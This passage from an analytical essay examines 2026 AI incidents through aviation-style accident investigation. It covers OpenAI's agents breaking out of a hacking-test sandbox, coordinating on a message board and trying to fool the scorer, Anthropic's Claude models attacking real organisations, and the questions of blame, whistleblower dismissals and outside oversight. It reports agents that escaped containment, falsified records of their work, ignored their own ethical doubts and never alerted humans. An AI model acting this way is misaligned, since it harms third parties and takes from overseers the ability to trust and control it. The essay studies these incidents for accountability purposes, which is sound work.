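Even if the agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they discussed only about 15 of the 700 that some model had solved. The same models worked on both kinds of task, so the tasks evidently made a large difference. Unsolved tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. OpenAI set both the tasks and the length of the runs, so either explanation points to the process.

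Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible by the permitted route. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. Either the estimate is too high, or OpenAI's models had already been getting some correct answers by forbidden routes. OpenAI's version of the scorer would not have detected this, because it didn't check how an agent reached its answer.

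OpenAI's own chronology makes it less convincing that the attack was an outlier that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents to coincide, as the company claims. On May 8, before there was any message board, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried to get out of its sandbox to reach them. Customers presumably give models tasks with missing files every day.

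The second half of the test is harder to apply, because OpenAI's evidence has no clean comparison between models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of IM1 and about 5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of each under equal conditions, IM1 was about 19 times as likely to take part, and the model mattered a great deal. If 95 percent of the agents it launched were IM1, the two models were equally likely to take part. Settling this would require OpenAI to publish how many agents of each model it launched and how long each could run.

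Some agents that found the message board refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." The refusers were almost certainly copies of the same two models, so their refusals can't serve as the second half of the test, which requires a better model in the same situation. The refusals do show that the situation did not force agents to join. How often agents joined is a better measure of disposition. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90 percent quickly took part.

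OpenAI's training records suggest where this tendency came from. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It accessed the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made such behavior more likely. Attempts to probe systems and find hidden files became more common during a training run that contributed to IM1. Agents also increasingly passed data to one another without permission. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

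This is good evidence that training rewarded the behavior, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused what happened in July. A firmer test would be to train the model again without rewarding the cheating and give both versions the same impossible tasks.

### What the agents were trying to do

Early accounts described the agents as more or less stumbling into the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues had read or scanned about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, which are the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In their findings, a "motive" is a reason that appears in this text.

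The agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours of setting up the board. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not reached in the permitted way. Most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

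| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main one was to understand the scorer for about 60 percent of them, and to find solutions or records for about 30 percent. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

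The investigators looked closely at 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate part of its task. Agents often wrote that it was out of bounds, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." There were exceptions, such as when an agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation.

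No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and those agents mostly wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could remove the second excuse with a process change that gives agents a way to report problems. But the agents hadn't looked for a way to report, so they might not have used one.

At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Signs that they were trying to deceive people were rare and weak.

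Some agents deliberately ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the others, which cheating for a higher score does not explain. Training to cooperate may be the reason, as one researcher suggested to the investigators, but their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

Horatau's account explains how the agents got out of the sandbox, but it doesn't predict that they would write down a good reason to stop and then carry on. That pattern is the best support for Mowshowitz's view, because a model that notices a limit and overrides it may do the same where there is no sandbox.

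The evidence has some weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI could also redact their report, and Wijk and colleagues say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions. The main findings are harder to dismiss than the percentages because they rest partly on quoted reasoning.

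### When the way out was already open

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organizations. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to break out of their sandbox, these models had internet access by mistake, although their instructions said that they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments.

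The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems. The false instructions also explain some of what they did next, since a model that believes it has no internet access can reasonably infer that anything it reaches is part of the exercise. This explanation fits a fourth case fairly well. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes that case, which Anthropic found later. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the system it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the test had no working exit. It then found an outsider's machine and attacked it, apparently believing the machine was part of the exercise.

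The false instructions explain Claude Opus 4.7's behavior much less well. It attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that the model recognized in all four runs that the system was real. In two, it assumed the company must be part of the exercise, but in the other two it continued without that assumption. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package after reasoning that this was "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 real targets and was the only one of the three to stop itself, though it too had got into a real organization's systems.

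Anthropic blames the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" for the harmful actions, and the cases support this. The models gave too much weight to weak evidence that everything was simulated, and always in favor of continuing. But they had different tasks, so the cases don't show which model was the most reckless. Anthropic could find out by giving all four models the same exercise in a sealed environment, with an imitation of an outside company that the models could reach.

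It is also unclear how often the models behaved this way. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs may never have come near a real system. If only 20 did, the rate among them would be 30 percent, which would suggest a far more worrying disposition.

SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes a security executive who said after the disclosure that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". This is good advice about what to rely on, but the model's judgment may still have played a part in what happened.

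Similar behavior has appeared in other settings. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarizes more cases, outside cybersecurity tests, that Anthropic reported in October 2026. In one, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation. In another, Mythos 5 queried a state database without paying the fee during ordinary work for a company researcher. Anthropic calls this pattern persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't finish its task.

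Other cases in the same report look like plain slips. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting forms, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. The mistake resembles a pilot reaching for the wrong handle, and a clearer page might have prevented it.

Meta has also admitted that its AI systems went rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, presumably including Google. One careless company is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be either the models or the processes around them. Companies that use similar training to make their models finish tasks may also use similar tests, including tests with the usual safeguards off.

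### Where the comparison with a pilot fails

An airline chooses its pilots' aircraft, schedules and training, but it hires people who already want to land safely, whereas a developer shapes what its model pursues. Dekker's question is why an action made sense at the time. IM1's agents clearly acted as they did because they were pursuing a passing score and thought the scorer would reject what they had. After a similar answer about a pilot, investigators would usually examine the cockpit, because the pilot's goal was sound, but for these agents they would examine how much weight the agents gave the goal.

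Copies of a model also make the same mistakes together. The control errors that Fitts and Jones collected were good evidence about cockpits because they came from many different pilots. About 700 agents joined the attack, but nearly all were copies of one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different model would have done the same. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is r, then n agents provide about as much information as

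n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 700 agents count as about 10. The agents were also reading one another's messages, which probably made the correlation higher. To learn whether the situation would lead most models astray, investigators have to put different models in it.

Investigators can read a model's written reasoning and rerun the model, neither of which is possible with a pilot. But a model's later account of itself may be unreliable. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.6 about the outsider's machine, it said in 79 percent of its answers that the machine had been built for the exercise, and in 21 percent that it was a real machine included in the exercise. Since the answers varied, they can't all report one belief that the model held during the attack. People misreport their actions too, as Vasquez did after the crash in Tempe, but investigators could check her story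 against the tablet's data. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified some of the records an investigator would use for such a check.

Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to generally assume that human operators act in good faith and do their best with the information they have. IM1's agents were not acting in good faith toward the scorer. The evidence suggests they were not trying to deceive people, but a deceptive model would benefit from this assumption because a staged mistake can leave the same transcript as an honest one. Assuming deception from the start is no better, since an investigator can then explain away any record that looks innocent. It is safer to leave the question open and rely on records the model could not have changed.

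### Whether every cause is organizational

OpenAI chose IM1's training tasks, rewarded some of its cheating and taught its models to cooperate. If these choices produced the disposition, every cause may seem organizational, with nothing left for the model to explain.

Finding an earlier cause doesn't rule out the later one. If it did, no accident could be attributed even partly to a pilot's actions. The C-47 pilot pushed the wrong lever because he had learned to fly in a B-25, but pushing it was still a cause of the accident. Under the stopping rule given earlier, a factor counts if someone could have changed it and there is evidence that it played a part. OpenAI could have changed the training reward, and it could have changed the model's disposition by retraining the finished model. There is evidence that both played a part, so both count.

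Knowing a model's disposition also helps predict how it will behave when customers use it with their own tasks and safeguards. A customer who knows that a model works around restrictions when a task is impossible can prepare for that without knowing which training run was responsible. The developer does need that history, to avoid producing the same disposition in the next model. METR has therefore asked companies to investigate both the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives.

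An organizational origin does not mean that anyone chose the result. OpenAI taught its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and they apparently learned to cooperate through whatever was available.

### Why the remedies differ

OpenAI is changing both the process and the model, and the two kinds of change protect against different things.

| | Changing the process | Changing the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
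| OpenAI's steps | Better-isolated sandboxes, less internet access, monitoring of models' reasoning | Rewards for stopping safely or reporting a broken task; training to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| What it protects | One environment, whichever model is in it | Every environment where that model runs |
| How it can fail | A capable model finds a gap | The lesson doesn't carry over to new situations, or later training undoes it |

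Process changes are usually easier to verify, since engineers can check whether a connection is closed. But they have to keep pace with what the models can do. OpenAI's repairs in early July lasted about a day before agents found another way out. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers who conducted the METR and Redwood investigation think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

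Changing the model would help in places that nobody thought to guard, but it is difficult to do well. Customers pay partly for persistence, and a model rewarded for declaring tasks impossible may learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard. The training tasks therefore have to include both impossible and hard ones, and someone has to know which is which. ExploitGym could only estimate how many of its own tasks were impossible.

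A developer also has to test each remedy without the other one hiding its faults. A new model that behaves well with production instructions and auto-review may do so only because of them, so the developer should also run it on impossible tasks with generic instructions, in an environment that is truly sealed. The developer should test a sandbox with the most persistent model available, because holding a restrained model is very little evidence that the sandbox is secure.

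## Who answers for an organizational failure

If error is only a symptom, it can seem that nobody is responsible. The on-call engineer let a test run because alerts about hacking were routine. The manager restarted it because nobody had mentioned the agents' message board, and the executive was in a hurry because competitors were. These explanations sound like excuses. This objection is especially serious for AI because a model can't pay damages or appear in court. If the staff are excused too, one company's agents could break into another company's systems without anyone having to answer for it.

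The objection is mistaken because explaining an action is different from excusing it. An explanation identifies what made the action likely, while an excuse is a reason not to blame the person who did it. Some explanations are also excuses. A pilot who grabs the wrong one of two identical handles has a good excuse, because he didn't know it was the wrong one. But if a manager overrules a warning to protect his bonus, the bonus completely explains his decision, and most people would blame him more because of it.

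People can also owe an answer without deserving blame. Even if every OpenAI employee had acted sensibly before the attack on Hugging Face, the company would still have owed Hugging Face an account of what happened, help with the damage and a plan to prevent another attack.

### Error, habit and recklessness

Airlines and hospitals have tried to decide in advance which conduct deserves punishment, an approach called just culture. The best-known version, which David Marx developed for hospitals, places risky habits between honest mistakes and recklessness.

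| Conduct | Example | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | An engineer misreads which machine an alert came from | Support the engineer and fix the display |
| Risky habit | An engineer dismisses alerts from hacking tests without opening the logs, because they have always been harmless | Coach the engineer and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | An engineer knows that agents have escaped and turns off the monitor to finish sooner | Discipline |

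The category depends on what the person knew and chose, not on how things turned out. If ten engineers dismiss similar alerts and one of those alerts precedes an attack, a company that punishes only the engineer who dismissed it is punishing that person for bad luck. The other nine also learn to keep quiet about what they did.

Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, goes further and argues that an organization can't punish and learn at the same time. His example is ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed after oxygen generators caught fire in the cargo hold shortly after takeoff from Miami, killing 110 people. Workers at a maintenance contractor had not put shipping caps on the generators, and prosecutors charged them. But their work card required them to distinguish "expired" generators from "expended" ones, and there were no shipping caps in Miami. A trade magazine defended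 the prosecution, arguing that workers need some fear of the courts, but Dekker replies that fear stops bad news from reaching the boss.

The ValuJet case is a strong argument against prosecuting those workers, but it doesn't show that all punishment prevents learning. Airlines dismiss pilots who fly drunk, and this is unlikely to stop a sober pilot from reporting a confusing switch. Punishment probably hinders learning most when staff can't tell beforehand what the company will punish.

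### The substitution test

James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, popularized a simple test for judging an individual's conduct. The investigator asks whether someone with similar training and experience, in the same position and knowing only what the individual knew at the time, would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the individual is unfair, and replacing them would achieve little.

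On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking evaluation did not need to stop. Someone else in their position would have known that the evaluation was supposed to involve hacking, but also that its agents were reaching other parts of the network. Many security engineers would probably have let the run continue, but this is a guess. The blind review of past alerts described earlier would count how many would do so.

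The test is less reliable when a whole team shares a bad habit, because any substitute from that team will share it too. An investigator can address this by giving the alerts to two groups of engineers, one from OpenAI and one from other companies. If both groups would have let the run continue, the warning was weak by the standards of the profession. If only OpenAI's engineers would have, the responder acted as their colleagues would have, and the fault lies in what OpenAI had taught its staff to accept. If the responder's colleagues would have stopped the run, the investigator should look more closely at the responder, starting with whether they were tired, new to the job or missing information.

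The test is harder to apply to an executive. The New York Times reported that when two employees warned of poor monitoring months before the attack, executives answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible. Another AI executive with the same launch date might well have given the same answer. But the executives could change the launch date, while the on-call staff had to work with the deadlines, staffing and monitors they were given. The executives also had weeks to decide and could have asked for more information.

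A fairer version of the test keeps fixed only what the person couldn't change. For an executive, that includes rivals, the law and the available technology, but not the company's own schedule. A competent substitute who heard that monitoring was poor would probably at least have asked how long improving it would take. On the reported facts, the executives do worse on this test than the responder. That still isn't enough to show recklessness, which requires that they understood the danger and had no good reason to accept it. The warning may have been vague, or someone in charge of security may have reassured them. The emails and replies would help settle this.

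A board may be accountable for a failure it knew nothing about. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, lists the decisions that employees made before the attack, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing after partial repairs. The campaign argues that the nonprofit must answer for these decisions because state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions. The members of the board's safety committee may never have heard about the June alert, but they still owe an explanation of why nobody was required to tell them.

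### Blameless post-mortems

Software engineers have their own version of just culture, the blameless post-mortem, which companies such as Google and Etsy made popular in the 2010s. After a service fails, the people involved write a timeline of what each of them saw and did. They list the contributing factors and give each repair an owner and a deadline. They assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and managers promise not to punish people for what they disclose. The engineer who typed the wrong command usually knows best why it was easy to type, and is more likely to explain this if they won't be fired for it.

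Like a blameless post-mortem, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack doesn't name the employees involved. OpenAI refers only to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders". This protects the June responder from public anger, which is reasonable. But OpenAI also leaves out who approved the restart of the evaluations on July 7 and what that person knew.

Blameless post-mortems were meant to protect people working close to a failure, but they can also protect the people who set the organization's goals. The timeline often starts with the first alert, so it leaves out decisions made months earlier about launch dates or monitoring. A company can correct this by starting the timeline earlier and describing decisions by role, for example by stating that a department head approved the restart and what they had been told. Readers could easily identify some senior people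 from their roles, but it is reasonable to expect senior people to explain important decisions in public.

An investigator who corrects for this can make the opposite mistake of stopping at the manager. Dekker criticizes a system for classifying pilots' errors in which investigators also blame the supervisors who failed to catch a bad pilot. He thinks this only moves the blame up a level. "A manager approved the restart" explains as little as "the pilot raised the wheels". An investigator still has to ask why restarting looked sensible, who was waiting for the results, and whether the approval process required anyone to ask about earlier trouble. But blaming the manager is fair if the manager knew about the danger and went ahead without a good reason.

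### Who writes the account

In its August report, OpenAI covered only the technical lessons of the attack and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents during training and testing. It does not appear to have published that review by late November 2026. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) relays a spokesman's list of what OpenAI had done since the attack. The list includes technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misbehaving agents, but no process review. It may be incomplete, and OpenAI may have used the review internally without publishing it.

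A company's own account can still be valuable. OpenAI had the logs and disclosed embarrassing facts, including the advice of June 27. The larger problem is that the company chooses which questions to answer. It may prefer a technical review, which leads to repairs it can announce, because a process review might trace the failure to a launch date or an executive's decision, and that finding would be much more useful to someone suing the company.

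The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research didn't fill this gap, because they studied only what the agents did. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave them only two of their six days on site. OpenAI staff had disagreed about how much the investigators should see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that research vice president Mia Glaese wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, worried that the investigators would get too little access.

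Outsiders knew even less about earlier AI incidents. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to work out the technical causes of failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. They noted that AI, unlike aviation, had no mandatory reporting with published analysis, so outsiders seldom knew the exact causes. In their method, annotators start with the system's purpose, which is usually known. They then look up similar systems in the database, infer how this one probably worked, and infer from that why it probably failed.

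Pittaras and McGregor applied the method to 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database. They found an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, but annotators marked 51 percent of all labels as only "potential". The method can also repeat mistakes, because a guess about one incident becomes evidence about the next. It didn't cover organizational causes, which are even harder to infer from a news story. A reader may be able to tell that a translation program lacked data in some language, but not that a manager overruled the person who noticed.

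The database has since grown to more than a thousand incidents but still relies mostly on public reports. Laws have changed more. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack probably would not qualify on that ground. However, the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers. The state keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish anonymized summaries from 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Neither law creates an independent body that investigates each incident and publishes the causes.

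### The October dismissals

Whoever writes the account depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which raised doubts about whether its employees would talk. Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, its security staff asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous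 meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had talked to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and says OpenAI had authorized this. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, she had access for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's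 source.

OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, via KJZZ) reports the company's claim that they did so more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that using Signal was not the sole reason and that it had no problem with Wang's access itself, which makes it harder to tell what she did wrong. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives good-faith mistakes, in a public statement reprinted by The Indian Express (2026).

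The dispute is partly about whether the rules were clear. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three say the company was developing its policies during the investigation. The substitution test would help here too. If other employees who worked with METR also used Signal and kept their jobs, OpenAI punished a common habit selectively, but if everyone else used approved channels, its case is much stronger. OpenAI could publish that comparison without revealing technical secrets.

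OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to pass concerns on promptly. According to OpenAI, employees have also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024, and the company acknowledges their right to report to government agencies. But a hotline is little use to someone whose job is to talk to outside investigators and who doesn't know which conversations are allowed.

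OpenAI's denial also gives employees little evidence that it didn't retaliate. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. OpenAI would therefore probably have issued a similar denial either way.

Even a modest loss of confidence could make a problem much more likely to go unreported. Suppose three people independently notice a problem, and each has an 80 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If each has only a 50 percent chance of reporting it, that rises to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The real increase could be larger, because colleagues who have heard about the same dismissals are likely to stay silent together.

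It is not known whether this has happened at OpenAI. The three say that former colleagues are afraid to speak, but the colleagues most likely to contact them may also be the most worried. Wang says the three were not the first to leave under suspicious circumstances. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed. However, outsiders hear about dismissals but seldom about employees who criticize the company and stay. OpenAI says heated debates about safety happen there every day.

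The dismissals show that OpenAI's outside investigation had no agreed protection for the employees who helped with it, or at least none that both sides understood. To learn whether staff have become less willing to speak, OpenAI could compare how many concerns they raised each month before and after October. A fall might just mean there were fewer problems, so OpenAI could also have an outside organization survey staff anonymously.

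### How air-accident investigators get the facts

Air-accident investigations are designed to address this problem by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent accidents. The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the United States, can't fine an airline or ground a pilot. But it can subpoena records and testimony, so an airline can't choose which employees the investigators interview.

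The NTSB relies on the industry for expertise. Airlines, manufacturers and unions can join an investigation as "parties" and send technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. The NTSB controls what they publish about the investigation. In 2018, it removed Tesla as a party to a crash investigation after the company released investigative information without approval. In the METR and Redwood investigation, by contrast, OpenAI could redact the investigators' report.

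Congress also barred the use of the NTSB's accident reports, including their conclusions about probable cause, as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use the factual records that NTSB investigators gather. A victim can therefore still sue over a broken part, and an employee has less reason to fear that the NTSB's opinion of a mistake will decide the case.

Pilots can use a confidential system run by NASA to report problems that cause no accident. NASA removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. These rules put just culture in writing, so a pilot can read them before deciding whether to report.

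Flying has become much safer under this system, but better engines, radar and training also contributed, so the improvement doesn't show how much the legal protections helped. The protections also don't prevent criminal cases. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash, even though the NTSB had also found fault with Uber.

An AI version of the NTSB would need to depend on a strict duty to report, because a plane crash is hard to hide but an agent's escape may be visible only in a company's logs. It would also need to publish early findings and correct them later. The NTSB took about 20 months to finish its Tempe report, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

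It would also need experts who don't depend on the companies, and these are scarce. Apollo Research, which will assess OpenAI's models, has already done several studies with the company. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Neither fact makes their work unreliable, but an assessor that OpenAI might buy is less independent of OpenAI than the NTSB is of the airlines.

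### Lawsuits and hearings

Without such an investigator, lawsuits are one of the few ways to force an AI company to disclose its decisions. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October 2026 and sued it in November. The public learned from the complaint that OpenAI had told the state about losing control of agents more than 80 times. If the case continues, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including about who approved the July 7 restart. A judge could also order OpenAI to make changes, which the NTSB can only recommend.

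The financial penalties may matter less than the orders. According to IBTimes UK, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The court could count violations differently, however, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Lawsuits can discourage candor. In California's case, Associated Press reports, the state cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. OpenAI published the research about a month after the disclosure, while the state was already investigating, so the effect on the company seems limited so far, though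 outsiders can't see what a company decides not to write down.

A lawsuit also encourages each side to tell a simple story. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames OpenAI's culture, which puts the whole failure on one company. OpenAI told CBS News that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted the evaluations. Neither side has much reason to look for contributing factors that weaken its case, and a settlement could end the inquiry before anyone finds them.

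Public hearings can reveal warnings that managers would rather not discuss. In February 1986, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that engineers had objected to the launch. Thiokol then took away much of his job and restored it only after members of Congress objected. His case supports compulsory inquiries, because NASA had not volunteered the information. It also supports protecting witnesses before they testify, since few can count on Congress to intervene for them.

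A body like the NTSB would probably be better at finding organizational causes than lawsuits or hearings, provided it could compel disclosure. It would have no case to win, and it could protect people who admitted mistakes. Courts would still have to compensate victims and punish recklessness. But no such body exists for AI, and until one does, giving up lawsuits to encourage candor would mean relying on companies to volunteer what their managers knew.

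### What the new evaluators will examine

AI companies have promised more access to outsiders, but most of the work is about models and safeguards. OpenAI announced its program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. The table compares the program with Anthropic's October agreement with METR.

| Evaluator | Main task or access | Organizational causes it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
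| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether training encourages models to undermine their developers, and whether tests and monitoring would reveal it | Choices about training and testing |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run, and how well monitors work | Gaps in tests and monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of internal alignment tests | Gaps in tests |
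| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Perhaps some training choices |
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like access" to offices, tools and systems | Potentially many, depending on what METR studies |

The OpenAI assessments could help explain how a process produced a bad tendency or failed to detect it. None of them is explicitly tasked with finding out why managers launched a model, or why staff let a test continue after someone noticed trouble. They are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review.

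The rules about speaking with employees make assessors less likely to discover organizational causes by accident. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches its team and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show who had heard about the message board and when. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

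According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Outsiders would at least know that some evidence was missing.

Anthropic's agreement looks more promising for this purpose. Hindustan Times reports that the company has told employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model design. An evaluator doesn't need to know a model's design to learn who approved a launch. But the access helps only if METR uses it to study the company's decisions as well as its models.

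OpenAI has also linked its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. According to ITPro, the company said it had agreed in the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Safety controls can include rules about who may restart a test as well as technical measures such as firewalls. If OpenAI accepts this broader meaning, it could give one of its assessors the unpublished process review and the records of the July 7 restart, and let that assessor publish its conclusions.
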